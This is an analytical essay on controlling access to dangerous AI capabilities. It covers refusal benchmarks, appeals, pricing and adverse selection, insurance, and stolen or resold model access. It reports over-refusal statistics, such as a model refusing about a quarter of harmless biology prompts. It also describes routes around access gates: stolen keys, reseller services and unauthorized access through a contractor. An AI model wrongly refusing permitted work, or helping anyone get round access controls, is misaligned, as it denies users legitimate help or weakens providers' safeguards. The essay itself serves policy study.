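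*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers judge the technical substance of a request and disregard the user's stated intentions. It scores requests on five dimensions, including the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users would ask for the same thing. Frequency matters because attackers are rare, so a request that thousands of honest programmers make every day is poor evidence of an attack. Frequency would not help distinguish an attacker from a defender when both ask for the same scan of the same code.

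For biology, the best comparison of models is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation SecureBio. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts, which fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as evading DNA screening | 249 | Nobody, except researchers testing the safeguards |
| Dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
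| Related biology, from harmless topics to safe questions about risky ones | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers gave the prompts to 52 models as an ordinary user would, so they tested the filters that tiered access would rely on, not the checks on people. Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the prompts in the two dangerous sets. Most models answered more than 98% of the prompts that everyone should be able to ask, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistakes were concentrated in safe questions on risky topics.

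Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about four times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt as a harmless one from this set. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in its May test, refused 67.2% of the dangerous prompts and no more than about 2% of the harmless ones, which made it more than thirty times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt. GPT-5.5 missed many more dangerous prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its refusals were much stronger evidence that a prompt was dangerous. The harmless set deliberately includes borderline questions, so these results would greatly overstate how often the models wrongly refuse harmless prompts in everyday use.

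Developers can do better on both counts. Between the first test and a repeat in July 2026, the share of dangerous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the harmless ones barely changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell to 52.3% over the same period, so a provider that tests its filter only once may soon be relying on an outdated result.

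BioTIER also shows that one company's strictness can achieve little on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues did not judge whether the answers were correct or useful, and a weaker model could mislead an attacker. But if an attacker refused by a strict provider can go elsewhere and keep half the original chance of success, each correct refusal in the pool saves $12.5 million instead of $25 million.

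Fewer figures exist on denying people access altogether. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. These cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, and roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. If the same proportion of all the bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, but the true figure is probably much lower because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In the second half of 2024, only about one appeal in 24 succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rise since then could reflect more mistakes or fairer reviews.

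### Appeals and tiers

Defenders of gates accept that some refusals will be wrong, but argue that a wrong refusal need not do much harm if the person can appeal or use a lower tier. Wybitul suggests that providers manually approve people who can't get the usual certificate in their country. He also suggests testing each new check on some users first, to measure how much it hinders them.

Appeals can undo most of the damage from wrongful refusals, provided that the reviewer learns something new. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants win their appeals within a week, leaving 400 without access. If the reviewer also believes a third of the 18 refused attackers, six get in and the expected harm rises from $50 million to $200 million. The reviewer is less likely to make this error after calling a client the applicant has named than after asking the applicant to explain again.

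Appeals also need someone who can act on them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described passing the identity check and still being turned down. Support staff replied that they had no way to take the case further. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher immediately. One complaint can't show how common this is, but it shows that two programmes can reach different decisions about the same applicant.

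A lower tier helps people the provider can't decide about. Suppose the check moves all 2,018 people it flags into a tier that preserves 70% of the value of access for honest users and lets attackers do a tenth of the harm. The 18 attackers in it would then add $45 million of expected harm. The tier is worthwhile only if full access is worth more than about $32,000 to each honest person in it, which could be true for a security firm but almost certainly isn't for a student. If the tier let attackers do only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold would fall to about $3,200. The case for a lower tier therefore depends heavily on whether the provider can separate the dangerous work from the rest, as Anthropic tries to do with its tiers.

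## Who stays when access costs more

A provider that can't tell attackers from defenders could drop the check and charge everyone for the average harm, which came to $5,000 per applicant in the pool of 100,000. But that charge covers the harm only if everybody pays it, and it will probably drive away a student who hunts bugs in the evenings but not someone planning to extort a hospital. Economists call this adverse selection and have studied it in the markets for used cars, loans and insurance.

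### How a market unravels

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a used-car market in which each seller knows how good their car is and buyers know only the average. To put his example in dollars, suppose that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from nothing to $20,000. Each car is worth 50% more to buyers, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of $10,000, however, only the owners of cars worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average car left is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no car is sold.

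Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. He argued that the price didn't simply rise to match the risk because, as premiums rose, the people still buying were increasingly sure they would need treatment, so the insurer's costs rose too. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did.

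Charging for risk can drive out honest applicants, which raises the charge for those who remain and may drive out more of them. Suppose 60% of honest applicants leave when access costs $5,000, but every attacker stays. The remaining 40,000 or so people must cover the same $500 million of expected harm, so the charge must rise to $12,500. If three quarters of them then leave, it must rise to $50,000.

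| Charge | Honest users who stay | Attackers who stay | Money collected | Charge needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 39,992 | 20 | $200 million | $12,500 |
| $12,500 | 9,998 | 20 | $125 million | $50,000 |

The provider collects less money at $12,500 than at $5,000, so raising the charge increases its shortfall. Whether this happens depends on how strongly honest users react to the price. If a 10% increase drives away 5% of users, the provider collects more and may eventually break even, but if it drives away 20%, the provider collects less. In the example, the charge stops rising at $50,000 if the remaining 10,000 users are banks and software companies whose work with the model is worth more than that. Otherwise, it keeps rising until only the attackers are left.

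The charge has also prevented none of the harm, since all twenty attackers still have access. It has only raised money for the victims, while driving away nearly 90,000 honest users. If the users who left at each step valued access, on average, halfway between the old charge and the new one, they lost about $410 million of value in total. Akerlof made a similar point about dishonest sellers, whose damage includes the honest business they drive out of the market as well as what they take from the people they cheat. By comparison, the 90% check in the last section stopped eighteen attackers and wrongly refused 2,000 honest people.

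### Why banks turn borrowers away

In 1981 the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why a bank may prefer to refuse some people, even if they offer to pay a higher interest rate, rather than charge all risky borrowers more.

Suppose two borrowers each want $100. The safe one has a project that will certainly return $120. The risky one has a project that returns $130 four times in five and nothing otherwise. At 18% interest, the safe borrower repays $118 and the risky one repays $94.40 on average, so the bank gets back an average of $106.20 per loan. At 25%, the safe borrower leaves because the loan would cost more to repay than the project earns. The risky borrower stays and repays $100 on average, so the bank makes no profit. At 30%, the risky borrower has nothing left to gain, and the bank still gets back only $104 on average.

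So if more people want loans at 18% than the bank can fund, it does better to keep the rate and turn some of them away. Stiglitz said in his Nobel lecture that this kind of credit rationing can exist even in a competitive market.

An AI provider with too many applicants for a dangerous model is in a similar position. Raising the price until the queue disappeared would leave a more dangerous group of users on average. Keeping the price down and limiting the number of users, as Anthropic does in its two higher cyber tiers, avoids this. Stiglitz and Weiss also argued that a higher interest rate pushes borrowers towards riskier projects. The closest equivalent here is probably that a user who has paid $50,000 for access has more reason to rent it out.

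### Letting customers sort themselves

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) explained how insurers can get customers to reveal their risk by offering a choice of contracts.

A car insurer might offer full cover for $900 a year, or a $700 policy with a $1,000 deductible, where the driver pays the first $1,000 of any damage. A driver who expects to crash once in ten years would pay an average of $100 a year in deductibles to save $200 in premiums, and takes the cheaper policy. A driver who expects to crash every three years would pay about $333 a year to save $200, and takes full cover. The insurer learns from their choices who is riskier, but careful drivers end up with less cover than they would like.

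An AI provider could try something similar by offering access for $5,000 with no further obligation, or for $500 if the user agrees to pay the first $1 million of any harm traced to their account. A bank's security team doesn't expect to cause any harm, so it takes the $500 offer. The attacker described earlier, who has little money and would rarely be identified, takes it too, because it saves $4,500 upfront and the attacker expects to pay only $250 for the harm. Since both choose the same contract, the provider can't tell them apart. A deductible sorts drivers because careless ones really do lose $1,000 after a crash, whereas this attacker expects to pay too little to avoid the cheaper offer.

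A menu can also fail to separate ordinary customers by risk. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) gives an example with two health plans. The generous plan is worth $40 more to sick people than the moderate one and costs only $30 more to provide for them, so they ought to have it. But if each plan's premium reflects the average cost of the people in it, the generous plan's premium is $60 higher, so the sick join the healthy in the moderate plan. Attackers, too, would usually do best by choosing whatever honest users choose.

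Rothschild and Stiglitz's model also assumes that each customer buys from only one insurer. In a later version by Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, the riskier customers buy a second policy that they don't disclose. An attacker could similarly divide the work between several AI providers, so that each saw only light use. A menu that charged heavy users more would then charge the bank the higher price but not the attacker.

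To separate attackers from honest users, a menu needs an option that burdens attackers more before any harm is done. Economists call this kind of action a *signal*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credits Michael Spence, who shared that year's economics prize with Akerlof and Stiglitz, with explaining how people can prove their quality by doing something visible and costly. For example, a firm might pay dividends despite the extra tax to show that it is very profitable. Signals work when they are easier to send for people with something good to show. An established security tester can easily provide a client reference, while an extortionist would have to do honest work to earn one. The documents required at a gate can therefore separate people whom a price menu cannot.

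Charging more for privacy might also partly separate attackers from other users. A provider could sell cheap access with full logging and human review, and more expensive access without them. Many attackers would pay extra to avoid the logs, but so would hospitals and law firms with confidential data, so the provider would still have to vet everyone who bought the private version.

### Evidence from insurance

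If customers know more about their risk than insurers do, people who buy more insurance should make more claims than others who look the same to the insurer. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié tested this in 2000, using a 1989 survey of French car insurance. Among drivers who had held a licence for three years or less, they compared those who bought only the compulsory cover for damage to others with those who also insured their own cars. After they accounted for what the insurer knew about each driver and car, the correlation between cover and accidents was close to zero.

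Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, checked whether better statistical methods would change the result. They took the 6,333 drivers in the same data who had held a licence for a year or less:

| Cover | Drivers | Made at least one at-fault claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory only | 3,998 | 302 (7.6%) |
| Comprehensive | 2,335 | 132 (5.7%) |

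Drivers with more cover made fewer claims, although these raw figures aren't adjusted for differences in age, job, region and car. When Maliar and Salanié adjusted for these with a neural network, the correlation was again essentially zero. They found no positive correlation in any reasonably large group of drivers, and two other machine-learning methods gave similar results.

This is good evidence that adverse selection can be negligible, but it probably doesn't carry over to attackers. A new driver may have little idea whether they are more dangerous than other people of the same age with the same car, but someone who applies for a hacking model in order to extort a hospital knows what they intend to do.

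Results from other insurance markets are mixed. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) reviewed studies of car, life, long-term care, crop and health insurance, and found that people with more cover were riskier, as expected, in some groups of policies but not in others. Where this link exists, it can also come from moral hazard. The review gives several reasons why it may be missing, including that customers sometimes have no useful private information or don't use it, that insurers sometimes predict risk better than customers do, and that cautious people may both buy more insurance and have fewer accidents. None of these reasons is likely to apply to somebody planning an attack.

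The clearest case of unravelling took place at Harvard University. Until 1995, Harvard paid much of the extra cost of its most generous health plan, and about 20% of insured staff chose it. Harvard then began contributing the same amount to every plan, so employees who wanted the generous one had to pay the whole difference. In *Paying for Health Insurance*, Cutler and Reber (1998) compared employees under the new rule with about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 full-time staff, whose two unions didn't accept the change until 1996. In 1995 the plan's enrolment fell by four percentage points in the first group and hardly changed in the second.

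Those who left the plan were about four years younger on average than those who stayed. The plan lost money, and the insurer raised its premium by about 16% after inflation. The extra cost of the plan for a family rose from about $500 in 1994 to $1,000 in 1995 and $2,000 in 1996, and enrolment fell to 8%. The people who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less on care than the plan's average, while those who stayed had spent 11% more. Harvard and the insurer closed the plan before 1997.

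Cutler and Reber estimate that a 1% increase in the total premium reduced enrolment by about 2%. At that rate, an insurer that raises its premium collects less money, as the provider did in the pool. They estimate employees' loss from adverse selection at 2% to 4% of Harvard's previous insurance spending. Harvard still gained overall, because competition between plans cut its premiums by 5% to 8%, mostly by reducing insurers' profits.

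Harvard knew how old its employees were, but its contribution to their health insurance didn't vary with age, so the plan unravelled as if Harvard hadn't known. An AI provider that can tell a bank from an anonymous freelancer could cause the same problem by charging them both $5,000.

Cutler and Zeckhauser compared Harvard with the agency that insures Massachusetts state and local employees. The state paid 90% of the cost of each plan, later 85%, so the generous plan cost employees only about $600 a year more than the cheaper ones, although its premium was roughly $2,500 higher. Enrolment in the generous plan fell only from about 30% to 27% by 1997. The agency also managed the plan's costs tightly, and cut its mental health spending from $25 million to $10 million a year. Of the people who moved from the generous plan to a cheaper one, 43% had been in the lowest quarter of spenders, while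 those who moved the other way were not unusually expensive. Selection therefore came from healthy people leaving, which is also how the pool unravels.

For an AI provider, the equivalent of the state's contribution would be a subsidy for honest users, like the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered its first Glasswing partners. The provider would first have to check who its users were, because subsidising everyone would also subsidise attackers.

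### Why insurers refuse people

Insurers often refuse customers they could legally charge more. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) reports that the four largest American health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual cover between 2007 and 2009. Conditions such as a past stroke can prevent people from buying nursing-home insurance, although fewer than a quarter of the people those insurers would reject enter a home within five years. Hendren asked why insurers didn't offer rejected applicants a higher price instead.

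His answer is that these people know things about their risk that the insurer can't check. The insurer can see that someone had a stroke. It can't easily find out whether her children will look after her, or whether she will keep up her physical therapy. If it offered her a policy, it would attract mainly the people who expected to need it. According to Hendren, no insurer can profitably sell any policy, or any menu of policies, to a group when the following holds for everyone in it (apart from people certain to suffer the loss):

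m × p/(1 − p) ≤ a/(1 − a)

Here p is a person's own chance of a loss, and m is the value to them of a dollar after the loss divided by its value without the loss. The average chance of a loss among everyone at least as risky as that person is a. The left side is the most the person would pay to have another dollar after a loss. The right side is what that dollar costs the insurer when everyone at least as risky also buys the policy. If someone has a 10% chance of a loss, and the people at least as risky average 25%, they will pay the insurer's price only if a dollar is worth more than three times as much to them after the loss as without it.

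To test this, Hendren used a survey that asked older Americans how likely they were to enter a nursing home, become disabled or die within a given time. He used insurers' guidelines to identify who would be rejected, and checked whether people's answers helped predict what happened to them after accounting for what insurers could observe. The answers did among people insurers would reject, but he found no clear evidence of such hidden knowledge among people who could buy insurance.

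Hendren then estimated the markup over the fair price that rejected people would have to be willing to pay for a market to exist. It was 82% for long-term care, 66% for disability and 42% for life insurance.

His results also help explain why earlier studies found little adverse selection in life and long-term care insurance. Those studies looked at customers whom insurers had already accepted, so the people with the most hidden information were missing. A market can look healthy because insurers reject these people, so its health isn't evidence that prices alone would be enough.

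Applicants for a dangerous capability may fall into similar groups. A bank's security team has a public record, and its intentions are mostly known. An anonymous applicant with no record could be a talented teenager or an extortionist, and a higher price would mostly drive away the teenager. Hendren's argument suggests refusing such anonymous applicants, or asking them for more evidence, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

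### When a price can work

Pricing works better when the seller can sort users into groups with different risks. Xu and colleagues, who priced AI agents from records of their work, found that this is possible when the agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a history of similar tasks. They argue that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent by itself. A provider could therefore set a sensible price for a company that only scans its own registered software, but would have much more trouble with a customer who can ask the model anything.

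A price can also be stable when honest users hardly react to it. If only 10% of them left at $5,000, the break-even charge would rise to about $5,560. If another 1% then left, it would settle at around $5,600. Large companies might well behave like this, but students would not. Users are also more sensitive to price when they have a close substitute. Harvard's staff could move to a cheaper plan from the same employer, and honest users could move to an open-weight model or a less careful provider.

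A gate makes this condition easier to meet because it lowers the charge. In the combined regime, about 95,000 users had to cover $50 million, or roughly $530 each. If a tenth of them left, the charge would rise only to about $585. Spreading the cost over more customers also lowers the charge. A developer with 10 million paying customers could raise $500 million by charging each of them $50, and few would leave over that unless a rival was cheaper.

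Finally, a price can keep out attackers who gain little from each attempt. The analysis so far has assumed that every attacker stays at every price, which is too pessimistic for some kinds of crime. Somebody who uses a model to write scam messages might make $300 from an account before the provider closes it, so a $500 joining fee would make the scam unprofitable. The fee falls hardest on people who keep getting banned, because they must pay it each time they rejoin, while an honest user pays once. But a fraudster can avoid the fee by paying with somebody else's account.

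Charging for access may even help more than it hurts if attackers are as sensitive to price as honest users. Suppose that twelve of the twenty attackers want money and expect to make less than $5,000. The charge drives them away along with 60% of the honest users. The remaining eight attackers add $200 million of expected harm, which the 40,000 remaining users cover by paying $5,000 each. The charge no longer has to rise, and it prevents $300 million of expected harm.

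But the criminals a $5,000 charge would deter are unlikely to be the ones who could cause a $500 million loss. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who expects to make less than $5,000 on average is hoping for less than $100,000. An extortionist hoping for $2 million at the same odds expects to make $100,000 and would pay $5,000 or even $50,000 for access. A charge high enough to deter this extortionist would drive out almost all honest users first. Prices therefore work better against spam and petty fraud than against the misuse that makes a capability dangerous.

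Some attackers aren't trying to make money. A person who wants to black out a city, or a government that wants to damage a rival's ports, has no profit for the charge to wipe out, so the charge can stop them only if they can't afford it. A charge of $50,000 might stop a lone extremist, but it would also stop a student, and a government's hackers would pay it.

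## Stolen and resold access

An extortionist who would pay $50,000 for access could instead use someone else's account. A thief with a bank's login looks like the bank to the provider, which has already approved the account and bills the bank for whatever the thief does.

The cloud security company Sysdig dates LLMjacking, the theft of access to large language models (LLMs), to May 2024. By 2026, the stolen access was supplying a busy black market.

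### A market in other people's accounts

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes thefts of AI access from financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that thieves ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a single day at some victims, and as much as $1 million before they lost access.

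Some criminals break into companies, and others run services that pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google's analysts believe Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. Jet Night would need about 16,000 subscribers to collect that much in a month. Google's analysts say resellers can pass these costs to victims "before compromises are detected" (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

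In September the Financial Times reported that illegal access to AI models had become a key commodity for cybercriminals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Access Becomes New Commodity for Cybercriminals* (2026). The newspaper interviewed John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. His researchers found sellers offering Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙's Chinese account of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿*. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account.

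Okta, a company that sells login software, found discounts of 70% to 90% on resold AI access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes one victim, a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April for use he had never authorised. Kirk also examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released in August, and found thousands of working logins for technology and AI companies. According to Okta, dealers give some of this material away to attract customers, so there is probably much more for sale.

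Some resellers open large numbers of fake accounts, rather than stealing real ones, and sell the free credits that come with them. Okta describes one such service, Poison Claude, which had 881 users. It collected accounts with $100 of free cloud credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official token price. At those rates each account's credit brings in only $5 to $15, so a $20 joining fee per account would make the business unprofitable. Identity checks, which Anthropic announced in April for some new accounts, would also hurt it. Both exclusion and pricing therefore work fairly well against fake accounts.

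This evidence doesn't show how many buyers are dangerous. Some live in China, where they can't buy American models directly, and many probably just want cheap help with programming. Buyers also may not get what they pay for. The security company Rapid7 found that some criminal AI services were little more than repackaged public models sold at inflated prices. Okta's researchers contacted a seller who wanted $40 for a "created" account, supposedly safer than a stolen one. The offer was a scam, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller.

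### How a stolen account gets past a gate

Most resold access seems to be to models that anyone can buy. Poison Claude, for example, offered versions of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet. Buyers avoid the identity check and most of the cost, but still face the safety classifiers that apply to ordinary users. A stolen account from a vetted security firm would be worth more to an attacker because the provider has loosened the limits on that account.

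The best-known theft of restricted access took place in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor.

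The group reportedly did no harm, but Anthropic's access controls don't deserve credit for that. Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use the model, and these people got in without its approval. An extortionist who knew the same contractor could have done the same.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, and he thought thousands of their staff probably did too. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of having it stolen during a year, the chance of at least one theft is 86%. Halving the number of people lowers it only to 63%. Anthropic's later caps of 25 and 75 users per organisation help, but they can't make theft unlikely across a large programme. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but this is a guess, because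 access by a forum group that included a contractor is weak evidence of what a foreign government has managed.

The pool's 90% check refuses eighteen attackers. If nine of them then got hold of approved accounts, the expected harm would rise from $50 million to $275 million, and the check would prevent $225 million of harm instead of $450 million. That is still far more than the $30 million the check was assumed to cost. Nine is probably too many for now, since neither Google nor Okta describes a market in accounts from the vetted cyber programmes. But as more firms join, thieves will have more of these accounts to steal.

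Theft also weakens bans and investigations. A provider can ban a stolen account, but the seller may replace it the same day, and the provider then has to recognise the same attacker on a new account. Records from the identity check lead investigators to the victim. Kirk warns that stolen access makes it much harder to trace an attack to its source.

### Who pays when a thief uses the account

A more basic problem with a risk charge on users is that thieves never pay it. Suppose a provider charges $5,000 for access to a dangerous capability. At the largest discount Google found, a criminal would sell the same access for $150, which most attackers could afford. The charge also makes stealing more attractive because it raises the price of legitimate access. Kirk argues that as models become more expensive, people have more reason to steal access than to pay for it.

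Some criminals run up the victim's bill on purpose, which the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". Business Standard (2026) reports that this was the most common technique for causing damage through AI systems that CrowdStrike saw in a year. A surcharge on tokens would help these criminals, since each stolen token would cost the victim more.

The account holder's bill also depends on how much the stolen access is used, and has little to do with the harm. An attacker who needs 2 million output tokens would add only $80 at Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million. A large company might never notice, even if the attacker used those tokens to shut down a hospital. By contrast, a reseller whose customers mostly write harmless programs could leave a bill of nearly $1 million.

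Theft weakens a price on the developer much less than a price on users. If the law makes the developer pay for harm done with its model, it owes the money no matter who typed the prompts. In the pool, the nine attackers with stolen accounts would add $225 million to the developer's expected loss, so it would have reason to spend heavily on safer logins and on spotting accounts that suddenly behave differently. It could also choose its vendors more carefully. The Mythos breach supports making the developer pay, since a charge on Glasswing's members would have given them no reason to watch Anthropic's contractors.

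### Models that nobody can take back

An attacker who can't get a stolen account may be able to use an open-weight model instead, and nobody can charge that model's users or cut them off.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. If so, stricter access controls at OpenAI or Anthropic would have prevented few of these attacks.

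Attackers can avoid paying to run open-weight models by using hijacked cloud computers. Google's analysts suspect that a group with links to China ran models this way, where commercial providers could not monitor its prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

Open-weight models put a ceiling on what a gate can achieve. Let s be an attacker's chance of success with the best open model, as a share of their chance with the restricted one. Refusing one malicious applicant in the pool then prevents

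$25 million × (1 − s)

of expected harm. If s is 80%, each refusal prevents $5 million, and the check that stops eighteen attackers prevents $90 million. Once s passes about 93%, the check prevents less than the $30 million it costs, and the provider would do better to drop it.

Open models limit the effect of prices in the same way. With an open model, the extortionist who expected to make $100,000 might be four fifths as likely to succeed, and so expect $80,000. The better model is then worth only $20,000 more to them. If it costs more than that, they will use the open one and remain four fifths as dangerous.

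The value of either regime therefore depends on the gap between the best restricted models and the best open ones, and that gap may be large for the hardest attacks. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) attributes the change in risk to progress in frontier models. If open models can't yet solve the same test, restricting access to the strongest models still provides important protection.

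But if open models closed the gap after six months, the pool's check would prevent $225 million of harm in its first year and nothing afterwards. A provider should therefore keep reviewing which capabilities it restricts, because restricting those that open models already have mostly inconveniences defenders.

### Who should guard the keys

Okta recommends passkeys, which tie a login to a particular device. It had not seen criminals use one in any of the fake sign-up campaigns it tracked, though it sells passkey software and so has an interest in the advice. Passkeys also protect only the login itself, and Kirk describes thieves who steal sessions that are already open. Okta's other recommendation, that providers issue only credentials that expire, is better against this kind of theft because a stolen credential soon stops working. Anthropic's decision to stop accepting API keys in its lowest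 cyber tier should help for a similar reason, since many of those keys last until somebody cancels them.

Google recommends spending caps and separate quotas for each model (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). A cap of $1,000 a month would end the million-dollar bills and make stolen accounts much less useful to resellers. But it would still allow 25 million output tokens at $40 per million, twelve times what the careful attacker needs, so caps protect the public less well than they protect victims' money.

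A cap may even make the account holder less careful, since it limits what they can lose from a theft. Suppose a security key costs $50 a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose also that one in a hundred stolen accounts reaches someone with a 5% chance of causing a $500 million loss. The average theft then causes $250,000 of expected harm to strangers. The table shows how much the key saves under different rules.

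| What a theft costs | Expected cost per theft | Saved each year by the key |
|---|---|---|
| Holder pays a token bill with no cap, say $100,000 | $100,000 | $900 |
| Holder pays a token bill capped at $1,000 | $1,000 | $9 |
| Holder loses a $5,000 deposit | $5,000 | $45 |
| Holder loses access worth $20,000 | $20,000 | $180 |
| Holder pays for harm, up to $1 million | $500 | $4.50 |
| Harm to strangers | $250,000 | $2,250 |

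With these invented numbers, the holder buys the key if they face an uncapped bill or could lose valuable access. A $5,000 deposit is slightly too small to persuade them. Liability for the harm is the weakest incentive, because serious attacks are rare and the holder pays for only a small part of the damage. If victims couldn't trace the attack to the account, liability would give the holder no reason to buy the key.

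Gated access therefore gives a security firm more reason to guard its keys than a modest risk charge does, provided that careless firms lose their approval. It gives a student less reason, since the key saves only $18 a year if access is worth $2,000 to the student. The ordinary token bill gives holders the strongest incentive, although nobody designed it for that purpose, and a cap removes most of that incentive.

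A firm that expects to lose its approval or deposit after a theft has good reason to keep quiet about it, just when the provider most needs to know. A sensible rule would punish firms that ignored basic precautions and spare those that reported a theft quickly.

Requiring the key is simpler. Buying one for each of the roughly 98,000 users who pass the pool's check would cost about $4.9 million a year and prevent about $220 million of expected harm. Anthropic's security rules for its higher tiers already work this way. A provider could impose the same rule under priced access, but then the rule would prevent the harm that the price was meant to prevent.

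Providers can also bear more of the loss. American law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. AI providers are also well placed to detect it. One Google Cloud customer who normally spent $180 a month alleged that a stolen key had cost $82,314 in two days, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*. A provider could easily have noticed that much use, which equalled about 38 years of the customer's normal spending. Google now blocks leaked keys that people try to use with its Gemini models. Hultquist argues that securing these accounts would also "protect the broader community from a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks", and a provider that refunded stolen use would have more reason to secure them.

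Google and Mandiant found that several companies had been billed for an AI service they had never switched on, because thieves had done so. A charge or deposit could not make a company guard access it didn't know it had. Requiring approval works better here, because a company that never applied has no approved access for a thief to use.

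## Does insurance make people more careful?

A spending cap limits how much an account holder can lose to a thief, which also gives the holder less reason to guard the account. Insurance can weaken that incentive much further, since a policy may cover the whole loss. Insured access reduces harm only if the insurer induces more care than its coverage discourages.

### Why full cover makes people careless

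*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses insurers that can see how much care a customer takes and insurers that cannot. The $50 security key from the last section, which cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 theft from 1% to 0.1%, shows why the difference matters. An uninsured account holder is better off buying the key, but it saves nothing for a holder whose policy covers the whole loss.

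An insurer that expects its customers not to buy the key has to charge at least $1,000 a year. Customers would be better off buying the key and paying a fair premium of $100. But an insurer that can't check whether they bought it can't offer that premium, because customers would pay the $100 and still not buy the key.

More generally, suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁. A customer whose policy pays q, and who cares only about average costs, will take the precaution if

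(p₀ − p₁)(L − q) > c

Full cover makes q equal to L, so the left side is zero and even a very cheap precaution isn't worth taking. A deductible can restore the incentive, but here it has to exceed about $5,560 ($50 divided by 0.009). A holder who must pay the first $6,000 of a loss will buy the key, and the fair premium falls to $94. But the holder then carries some of the risk they wanted to insure.

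An insurer that can check for the key doesn't need a deductible. It can charge customers $1,000 without the key and $100 with it, and still pay the whole bill after a theft.

### Whose care is at stake

An attacker who uses an AI model to extort a hospital isn't being careless, so the economic model of carelessness doesn't describe them. Insurance could make an honest user guard their account less carefully. But even without insurance, liability for harm to strangers gave account holders almost no reason to buy a security key, so insurance would remove little incentive.

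Deployers have more precautions to neglect, because they choose their customers and can monitor them. Raising premiums after a claim, as insurers often do, would work badly here. If deployers each drew 1,000 customers at random from the pool of 100,000, only about one deployer in 100 would ever serve an attacker who succeeded. Careless deployers would usually have the same clean record as careful ones, so insurers would have to inspect deployers' checks on customers.

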